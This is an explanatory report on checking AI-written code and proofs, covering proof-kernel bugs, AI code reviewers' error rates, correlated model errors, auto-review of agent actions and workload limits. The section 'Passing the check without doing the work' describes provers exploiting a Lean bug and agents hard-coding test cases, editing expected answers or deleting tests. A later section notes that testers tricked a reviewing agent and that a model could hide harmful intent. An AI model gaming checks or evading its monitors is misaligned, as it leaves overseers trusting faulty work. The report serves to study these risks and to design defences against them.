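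In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof was false and exploited separate bugs in the two programs. De Moura, who created Lean, says its developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

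Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) takes the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both programs updated.

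Lean has since added four more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by a Lean engineer. The proof should eliminate programming mistakes in that kernel, though not in the compiler. The argument is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. The new kernel can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds, so running several kernels takes very little time compared with having a person read a proof.

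### Passing the check without doing the work

An AI system trained to pass a check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. Until version 4.20.0, the proof assistant Lean had a bug that let one command report success when the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover released in 2025, depended on this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to find and use any loophole that raises the reward. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because the training rewards a false proof that passes as much as a real one.

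Software tests are easier to exploit than a proof checker. Suppose the company tells an agent to make the sorting function pass a test in which 2, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 2. The agent could:

- write a special rule that returns 1, 2, 2 for that exact list
- change the expected answer in the test to 1, 2
- delete the test.

Each leaves the company with a faulty function that passes every test. Developers who treat passing tests as proof of correctness, as some interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did, wouldn't notice the fault.

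The company can prevent most of this by not letting agents edit existing tests. It can also keep some tests hidden and generate new inputs for each run, which makes special rules useless. When a test does need to change, a person should read the change. If 5 percent of the week's changes altered a test, reading those would take 125 of the reviewers' 500 hours. That is a lot, but one weakened test can let through faults in every later change that relies on it.

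### How much software can people specify?

Few programs have specifications as complete as a theorem. The best example in de Moura's March talk, *Lean* (2026), is zlib, a file-compression library. A general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean, and the converted code passed the library's tests. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura says nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

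Lossless compression has an unusually clear requirement, that decompressing a file must give back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. People must also require that files get smaller, though not every file, because no lossless method can shrink them all. They may also care about speed and memory use, which a proof doesn't cover unless someone has written them down as requirements.

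AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Line counts exaggerate the difference because AI proofs can be wordy. People later cut another AI proof, about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

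Ordinary software is still harder to prove correct. Slides from Lean (2026) describe tools that take a program and its specification and generate the statements somebody must prove. According to the slides, this approach has not scaled so far in proof assistants. Proof is therefore most practical for small, rarely changed components that much else depends on, such as compression, encryption or a proof checker. It would be difficult to apply to 10,000 weekly changes to a shop's software, where the requirements may change as often as the code.

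Partial specifications can still help there. The company may be unable to specify everything its checkout should do, but it can require that the amount charged equal the sum of the prices, taxes and delivery fee, less any discount. A program can test that rule on every order, and reviewers can focus on whether the discount makes sense.

### Should people stop reading all the code?

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks requiring a person to inspect every change is no longer viable. Her *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) argues that teams should use programs to check formatting, known security problems and anything else with a definite answer, and that they should also write their main design decisions as automated checks. The shop could have a check that fails whenever code outside the payment system reads a card number.

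People would then read only the changes that cross a security boundary, alter the basic design or could do widespread damage, plus any others the team felt unsure about.

Laycock was replying to Brian Houck of DX, a company that measures software teams. Laycock says Houck worries about automating review because, besides finding bugs, review spreads knowledge, trains junior engineers and gives a team shared responsibility for its code, and automation would remove these benefits. Laycock wants the same benefits but thinks teams should get them earlier, by designing together and programming in pairs, so that they start discussing whether a change is a good idea before it is finished.

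The software company's reviewers can read only a fifth of its changes, which supports Laycock's case against inspecting every one. But pairing can't replace those readings one for one. If the 20 reviewers spent their 500 hours working in pairs, they would have 250 hours of joint attention, or 90 seconds per change, so they would have to spend it on designs and specifications that govern many changes at once. Review by exception also depends on recognising the exceptions, so a dangerous fault in a change that looks routine would go unnoticed unless an automated check caught it.

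Even if proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what the software should do. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) observed that formal verification can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. The same reader expected easier proofs to help with this too, because people can revise a specification and quickly see what follows from it.

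Even in mathematics, it can be unclear what a problem is meant to ask. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that an AI system solved while the posted wording was vague and nobody was sure what Paul Erdős had meant. Trying to write a formal statement can expose such gaps. The wording of Erdős Problem #978 changed after people tried to formalise it and found that it needed several extra conditions.

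People may understand every proposed specification of fairness and still disagree about which to use. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and that 80 applicants in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. Software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those applicants. It would satisfy a rule that everyone who would repay must be treated alike, but fail a rule that both groups must have the same approval rate. To satisfy the second rule, the bank could refuse 20 people in the first group who would have repaid, or lend to 20 in the second who would not. A program can check either rule on every application, but the bank and its regulators have to choose between them.

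Some decisions also depend on circumstances that nobody thought to include in the rules. An applicant may have missed three payments while in hospital, and a loan officer might reasonably make an exception. The bank could then add a rule about hospital stays, but the next applicant may have a different reason.

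## Using AI to review AI output

A program can check a change against a rule only if somebody has written the rule. An AI reviewer, usually a language model that reads the change and may run the code, can also notice faults that nobody thought to forbid. It could read all 10,000 of the software company's weekly changes, but how much that helps depends on what the company lets it decide:

| What the AI reviewer does | What people still do | When a fault gets through |
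|---|---|---|
| Points out possible faults | Read every change, including the parts the AI didn't mention | Both miss it, or the person dismisses a correct warning |
| Decides which changes people see | Read those changes and a random sample of the rest | The AI doesn't select it, or the person misses it |
| Approves changes alone | Decide what it may approve, and measure how often it is wrong | The AI misses it |

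Suppose an AI reviewer catches 55 percent of faults and wrongly objects to 9 percent of sound changes. If it only points out faults, it and the human reviewers would together miss 18 of the week's 100 faults, provided their misses were unrelated. But the human reviewers would still need 2,500 hours to read every change, and they have 500.

The AI would flag 946 changes, of which 55 are faulty. About 94 percent of the flags would be false alarms, because sound changes outnumber faulty ones 99 to one. Reading all 946 would take reviewers 237 hours, and at their usual detection rate they would catch 33 faults. If they spent their remaining hours reading other changes at random, they would catch about three more, and 64 faults would get through.

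If the AI instead sent all 946 changes straight back to the agents, and they repaired every real fault, only 45 faults would get through, and no one would have to read any of the changes. Adding people makes the result worse here because they wrongly dismiss 22 correct objections. They would probably dismiss fewer if the AI marked exactly where to look. If they confirmed 50 of the 55 faults, about 47 would get through, and the agents wouldn't have to rework 891 sound changes.

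### How often AI reviewers are right

The rates in the example are close to those Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured for three Claude 5.5 models in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Each model reviewed the same 90 patches (proposed fixes) to Django, a Python web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The models accepted 65 to 78 percent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 to 51 percent at high effort. Across all effort levels, they raised 27 false alarms in 315 reviews of correct patches.

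One set of tests had already missed these faults, so they were probably harder to find than most. Even with the largest model, Opus, a review cost about nine cents on average, so reviewing 10,000 similar changes would cost less than $900.

AI companies have published more about how often their reviewers' comments are useful than about what the reviewers miss. OpenAI's earlier CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticised code, was built for simpler tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe its successor, which can search a whole codebase and run code. They deliberately accepted that it would miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to make the comments that maximise

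chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fault would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 29 percent chance of being right. If the fault could take 100 hours to fix, a 0.3 percent chance is enough. An AI reviewer tuned for everyday code may therefore leave out possible faults that a payments team would want flagged.

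At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the AI reviewer's comments. Anthropic announced its own reviewer in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, and the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. A team of agents reviews each change and tries to filter out false alarms. Each review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so 10,000 reviews would cost at least $150,000.

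Neither company reported what share of real faults its reviewer misses in ordinary work. Engineers may also ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the 1 percent figure could be too low.

Results from outside the companies look worse. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5 percent of human reviewers'. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested AI reviewers against lists of known issues. Claude Code running Claude 4.8 Opus found 13 percent of the issues, and 16 percent of its comments matched a listed issue. OpenAI's Codex found 5 percent, and 28 percent of its comments matched. The test counts useful comments about unlisted issues as wrong, and the paper was promoting a rival tool. Still, both tools missed most of the known issues, which is a reason not to treat an AI reviewer's lack of comments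 as approval.

AI reviewers can be valuable even when many of their comments are wrong, because they examine things people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. One said of an AI's finding, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out." *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in that study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human review. However, GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct.

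### Do AI comments help human reviewers?

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. The developers reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review from ChatGPT, and some with a supposedly automated review that listed every planted fault.

ChatGPT's review increased the number of minor faults developers found, but not the number of serious ones. Developers kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those working alone looked in more varied places. ChatGPT was using GPT-4, so a current model would probably find more faults. But even the review that listed every planted fault saved developers no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

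AI may be able to save more time on larger changes, and many developers believe it speeds up their reviews. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. Of those who answered questions about AI's effects, 78 percent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent thought it had made their reviews faster.

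People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, so the result doesn't show that AI made their problem worse. But it still makes it hard to argue that adopting an AI reviewer is enough to solve the problem. Only 9 percent of the people invited to the survey gave usable answers, and the survey measured their impressions, not the faults they missed.

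The respondents also chose the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen others use. The most popular general strategies were:

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
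| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |

The ranking favours common strategies, because people could choose only those they had encountered. Only 12 percent had seen review training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10 percent put this strategy in their top two.

Several of these strategies return work to the author, who can fix a problem before it takes up anyone else's time. An author who has read the change can also explain it. One interviewee described asking authors why they had made a choice and being told that the AI had made it and they had left it in. If the author is an agent that nobody is directing closely, someone still has to decide what the change is meant to do.

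Reviewers worried about relying on AI too much. Among those asked about AI review, 46 percent said that after using it, they feared at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Newman and colleagues found useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or wordy comments, but none for over-reliance. A good AI reviewer may also give an organisation less reason to keep its people skilled.

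### Letting AI decide what people read

An AI reviewer saves the most human time when people don't have to read everything it reads. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes a simple version of this for open-source projects. Claude Code or Codex sorts a batch of incoming changes into those that look safe, need work or are risky. Osmani spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe and reads the risky ones carefully, but personally makes every decision to accept a change.

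Meta's RADAR system, which lets some low-risk changes through without a person, automates more of the decision. For changes written by AI agents, Adams and colleagues describe three checks that a change must pass to avoid human review:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and any source of changes without a good safety record.
2. The risk score must be low enough. Only the safest 20 percent of changes qualify by default in some parts of Meta, but the safest 50 percent qualify for types of task with a strong record.
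3. A language model reads the change. It must find no sign of risk and give its approval a confidence of at least eight out of ten.

A type of task qualifies only if it has gone 60 days without causing an incident and few of its changes have been reversed or rejected. Meta also loosened one of its risk limits from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety, but they didn't assign changes to the two limits at random, and other parts of the system changed over the same period.

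A company that uses risk scores to choose which changes people review still has to sample the rest. At the example company, 40 of the week's 100 faults are in the 9,000 changes that the score doesn't flag. Suppose the agents started making a new kind of fault that the score didn't detect, and the share of faults in flagged changes fell from 60 to 30 percent. Reviewers would catch 18 faults a week instead of 36, and without a sample of the unflagged changes, they might conclude that the agents had improved.

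A random 1,000 of the unflagged changes would suggest the opposite, because reviewers would find an average of 4.7 faults a week there instead of 2.7. One week's figures wouldn't be enough to be sure, but over ten weeks reviewers would find about 47 faults instead of 27. Counting incidents can also show that a score is failing, but only after the damage is done, and Adams and colleagues note that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident.

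Companies can also have people review only the outputs the AI is unsure about. This works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. A confidence score of eight out of ten has no definite meaning until someone checks how many outputs with that score were faulty.

Agreement among several models can be used as a sign that an answer is right, but models can also agree on a wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9 percent) were wrong, judged by the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. An organisation that sent people only the items on which the models disagreed would miss all 29 errors.

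### Letting AI approve work alone

Approval by AI is most useful when an agent acts too quickly or too often for a person to keep up. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes such a system for Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do limited harm, and must ask a person before acting outside it. With auto-review, a second agent answers these requests instead.

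Of an illustrative 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A person would therefore answer three requests instead of 720. This may be safer than asking each time, because some users had become so tired of requests that they switched the restrictions off or approved whole classes of commands in advance.

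An approval rate of 99 percent doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. To estimate that, OpenAI tested the reviewing agent on invented cases in which an agent oversteps, for example by deleting something it can't restore. The reviewing agent refused 90.3 percent of them. If all seven of its refusals in real use were right, and real cases were as easy to recognise as the invented ones, it would have wrongly approved about one of the 10,000 actions. Testers also tricked it into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that developers can't rely on the reviewing agent to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do harm inside the sandbox.

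AI review without people is still unusual for ordinary code. In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47 percent said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82 percent said developers reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before accepting it. Kerner (2026), in the technology news outlet VentureBeat, reports that 377 engineers and managers took part and that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

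Three quarters of the respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking these flags catches false alarms but not the faults the tool misses, which are more dangerous.

Survey respondents also chose who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system puts it into use. Almost half chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent chose the person who approved it. An organisation that lets AI approve work should decide who is accountable beforehand, because the person who requested a change may have had no say in how the AI reviewed it.

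### When two checkers miss the same faults

A second AI reviewer seems an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the first misses 20 percent of faults and the second misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. But the faults that fool one model often fool another, and their errors are then correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

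m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one reviewer tells you nothing about the other. For these two miss rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.61, at which point the second reviewer misses everything the first one does:

| Correlation | Faults both miss, out of 100 | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.26 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
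| 0.36 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.61 | 20.0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches 60 percent of all faults, which would look respectable if that reviewer were tested alone. But it catches only 11 percent of the faults the first reviewer missed.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, training simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 when two models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

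The models' accuracy often matters more than whether they come from different companies. In the example, replacing the second reviewer with a less similar one might lower the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the two reviewers would then miss the same 13.1 percent of faults. If the replacement instead missed only 20 percent of faults, with the correlation still at 0.36, the share missed by both would fall to 9.8 percent.

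Other measurements also show that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate model won't necessarily be better at reviewing another model's output.

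Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The number would never exceed about 2.6, however many similar judges Kohli added. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

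None of these tests covered missed faults in code. Osmani reports an engineer's comparison of four AI review tools on 146 real changes. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool, which suggests that adding a different tool can catch many more faults. But a place that only one tool flags may be a false alarm, and the comparison can't reveal faults that all four missed. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a better test, in which researchers would plant known faults and compare reviewers from the same model, related models and independent ones.

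People can also share an AI's blind spots. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment looked mainly where the AI's review pointed, so they were likely to miss what it missed. Reviewers might add more by reading the code before seeing the AI's review, though that would take longer.

### Who checks the checker?

If nobody can trust an AI's code without a check, it seems inconsistent to trust an AI's review of that code. Another AI could check the review, but its work would need a check too. Naito raises a version of this objection to AI tools for reviewers.

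The best reply is that people can measure the AI reviewer's error rate without checking every verdict. They can test it with planted errors, as they would test human reviewers, and the number of planted errors they need hardly depends on how many changes it will later review.

Testing an AI reviewer is also cheaper than testing people. The best setting in Shen and colleagues' study accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches, so its miss rate could reasonably be from 33 to 58 percent. Estimating it to within about five percentage points would take roughly 380 faulty changes. People would need 95 hours to review them at 15 minutes each, but Opus could do it for about $33. The company can also run all the tests at once if each AI review starts afresh. Doing that with people would skew the result, because they notice more faults when faults become common.

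Somebody still has to know the right answers. Shen and colleagues corrected 11 of their 90 labels. Seven patches had counted as wrong only because a test required a detail that was not in the original request, such as the wording of a message. For 32 of the 55 patches still labeled wrong, it is debatable whether the request required what the test checked. Without those 32, the study no longer shows that more effort reduces mistakes. People may also rely on AI to decide the right answers. One of the 45 scientists who judged the paper reviews used Claude Code to check whether an AI reviewer's criticism was valid.

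An AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut that number by more than half.

Reviewers can sometimes detect shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error.

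An error rate can also go out of date when the model is updated. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so an update can change both the faults and the reviewer's ability to find them. Trębacz and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers acted on 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex and 53 percent of its comments on human-written code. The researchers considered these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer was still effective on its own model's work. But the reviewer also found a smaller share of known faults in Codex's code than in people's, so a company should measure the reviewer's error rate separately for AI-written and human-written code.

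The reply is therefore strongest for faults that people can recognise and reproduce. The software company could plant hundreds of currency mix-ups and count how many its AI reviewer catches, but it can't plant a kind of fault nobody has thought of. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether a model is learning to evade its own checks.

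## Limiting volume and the damage an error can do

Human and AI reviewers both miss faults. A company can respond by producing less, so that reviewers have time to read everything properly. It can also accept that some faults will get past every check, and limit how much harm each one does.

If the software company held its agents to 2,000 changes a week, the total reading time would match its reviewers' capacity:

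| | No limit | Limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes read properly | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Faults caught | 12 | 12 |
| Faults that get through | 88 | 8 |
| Faults that get through, per 1,000 changes | 8.8 | 4 |

The number of faults that get through falls by 91 percent because the agents make fewer faulty changes and the reviewers can read every change. The reviewers work no harder and catch no more faults than before.

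### A daily limit for each reviewer

American law has long limited the workload of people who screen cervical smears for precancerous cells. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the limit goes back to 1987 reports of "Pap mills", laboratories that paid screeners to rush.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. At the fastest pace allowed, that is just under five minutes per slide. The limit applies to all the laboratories a person works for combined. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on the screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.

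The laboratory must also have a second qualified person re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners called negative before patients get their results. These include randomly chosen cases and cases from patients at higher risk. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must re-examine any normal smears it still has from that patient's previous five years. This can reveal mistakes that the 10 percent check missed.

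If the software company copied these rules, each reviewer could read 20 changes in a five-hour reviewing day. Rereading a tenth of the approved changes would take about 45 of the team's 500 hours, so the weekly limit would drop from 2,000 changes to about 1,800. The second reading would catch only about one more fault every two weeks. With planted errors, the team could tell much sooner whether a reviewer's reading had become less accurate.

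A legal maximum can still be too high. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, though changing the number alone wouldn't be enough. In a document on revisions to New York's standards, the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, lists a limit of 80 gynecologic slides.

Some laboratories use imaging systems that select parts of a slide for the screener to look at. If those parts look normal, the slide counts as half a slide toward the daily limit, so a screener can get through 200 a day at 2.4 minutes each. A research summary in CAP Today concluded that faster screening cancels out the extra sensitivity that imaging provides, and that the limits for these systems were too high for most screeners. A company that halves the time its reviewers spend on each change because an AI has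 already read it could lose the benefit of the AI in the same way.

### A monthly limit for each author

If the amount of work reviewers check is limited but the amount arriving is not, the excess waits in a queue or goes through unread.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried to limit the supply. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October, each submitter may send in two papers per calendar month and have three active at once. Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation.

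Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks (quoted in the technology publication 404 Media; Gault, 2026). Without a limit, this burden fell on other authors. The new limit shifts some of it to honest authors who have three papers ready in the same month.

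arXiv's limit on papers per person hasn't yet reduced total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, while growth over the previous two years averaged about 2.8 percent a month. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have risen further without it. But arXiv doesn't limit the number of people who submit, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each could have produced October's total. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by taking turns to submit.

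The software company has an easier problem because it controls its own agents. It can stop them from starting new work whenever the changes waiting for review would take more than 500 hours to read.

### Smaller changes

A company can also limit the size of each change. At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours to read. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often had to start a review again after asking for a correction, which would bring the total to four hours.

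Suppose the agent splits a 400-line change into eight changes of 50 lines. Reading them all still takes two hours, and checking that they fit together takes perhaps another half hour. But a correction to one part adds only 15 minutes, because the reviewer rereads 50 lines instead of 400. Splitting the work saves time if more than about 29 percent of the large changes would need a correction.

Submitters can still evade a limit on size by splitting their work into smaller pieces, or a limit on number by making each piece larger. Gault reports that arXiv has seen more "salami papers", in which researchers get several articles out of one study. A limit on total lines, or on the hours needed to read them, is harder to evade than either limit alone.

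### What the company gives up

With a limit of 2,000 changes, the company gives up 8,000 changes a week to keep out 80 faults, or 100 changes per fault. It also gets no more changes than its programmers wrote before it used agents. The changes may be cheaper and better, but customers who hoped for new features sooner will have to wait.

Suppose a change is worth €200 on average, and a fault that gets through does €30,000 of harm. The limit costs €1.6 million a week in lost output and prevents €2.4 million in harm, so it is worth having. But if customers and other outsiders bear 70 percent of the harm, the limit saves the company only €720,000. The company then makes more money without the limit, even though the company and outsiders together are worse off.

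Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival with no limit can offer five times as many changes, and customers may not learn how many are faulty until much later. This is a good reason to apply such limits to a whole industry, as the American smear rules do, so that no laboratory can legally win business by having its screeners read 300 slides a day.

The company can reduce the cost by dropping its least useful changes first. If the 8,000 changes it gave up were worth €80 each, the limit would cost €640,000 and pay for itself even if the company bore 30 percent of the harm. Chen and Stratton's figures suggest that many changes may be worth little. The company could also limit only the changes that people must read, such as those to payment code, and rely on automated checks for the rest.

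### Charging for reviewers' time

Patent offices and courts can't tell outsiders' AI agents to slow down. For institutions like these, Naito proposes a system that limits the load on reviewers without anyone judging whether a submission is good. A program counts features such as claims, pages and references, divides each count by the median for past submissions, and multiplies the results:

S = max(1, f₁/m₁)^w₁ × max(1, f₂/m₂)^w₂ × …

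Here f is the count, m is the median, and w is a weight that the institution estimates from its records of review time. Suppose an application has twice the median number of claims, three times the median length and half the median number of references. If all the weights are 1, its score is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The short reference list doesn't reduce the score, because features below the median count as 1.

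The institution then fixes the hours its reviewers work each week, for example at 100. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Any submission with a score above a threshold, or from someone who has used up their allowance, must first meet a cost. Naito argues that this cost must:

- involve no judgement of the content
- take up no reviewer time
- consist of a verified person's time, since a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many others
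- apply to each submission separately.

One way to meet these conditions is to make people wait in an office that checks their identity. If the basic wait were two hours, a submission scoring three times the threshold would require a six-hour wait. Naito offers this example only to show that the conditions can be met together, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

Waiting is harder for people who are disabled, live far away or can't afford to miss work. A company can hire people to wait. If it pays them $30 an hour and an application is worth $10,000 to it, only a wait of more than 333 hours would deter it. Identity checks also create personal data. Delay can violate a legal right to a timely decision, and a quota could deny the right of access to a court. Naito would therefore secure each submission's legal date at filing, limit the wait, grant hardship waivers and give urgent proceedings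 priority. The main argument for accepting the remaining drawbacks is that overloaded institutions already ration review through delay, careless reading or favouring applicants with good reputations.

The system limits reviewers to the fixed hours, but it doesn't guarantee that the queue will stay short. If demand equals capacity today and grows by 30 percent a year, reviewers will have time for only about 7 percent of the demand after ten years. Applicants will also learn to keep their scores low. After the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims without narrowing the protection they sought.

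In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed growth rates, the full system delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. Most of that advantage disappeared if applicants learned to evade the score within about six years. A simple limit per verified person was more robust and seems the better place to start.

### Five ways to contain a fault

Even with the limit of 2,000 changes, eight faults a week get through. The company can reduce the harm they do with automatic controls:

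| Control | What triggers it | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: a small share of users gets a change first | The next stage starts when a set time has passed without signs of a fault | Faults that show up quickly, and early users who resemble the rest |
| Automatic rollback: the system returns to the previous version | Errors or crashes exceed a threshold | A previous version that still works, and effects that the system can undo |
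| Spending and rate limits: the system refuses further actions | A total, such as money spent in an hour, reaches its limit | A count that covers all agents together |
| Restricted permissions: an agent can't take certain actions at all | The agent attempts an action it has no permission for | Enforcement by software that the agent can't change |
| Automatic halt: everything stops | A measurement leaves its normal range | A safe way to stop, and someone who can decide when to restart |

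None of these controls requires a person to judge each action. People asked to approve every action would soon do so out of habit.

A company that limits each agent's spending or the size of each refund also needs a limit on the total across all agents. If each agent may refund up to €5,000 a day, 1,000 agents can refund €5 million a day. A limit of €500 per refund is easy to get around, because an agent can make four refunds of €500 instead of one of €2,000. Reid and colleagues add that when agents from different organisations interact, they can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, a shop can limit its own agent's orders but can't control how a supplier's agent responds to them.

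Thresholds for halts and rollbacks are hard to set. If ordinary variation exceeds the threshold in one check out of 1,000, a program that checks every minute will stop the system more than once a day when nothing is wrong. Staff may then switch the control off. Requiring two bad readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one every two years, if the readings are independent, but the program would react a minute later.

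### Releasing a change to 1 percent of users

Suppose the company's shop has a million customers who each place one order a day, and a faulty change charges them twice. A monitoring program takes an hour to detect the fault. In that hour, the change would overcharge about 41,700 people if every customer got it at once, but only about 417 if 1 percent did.

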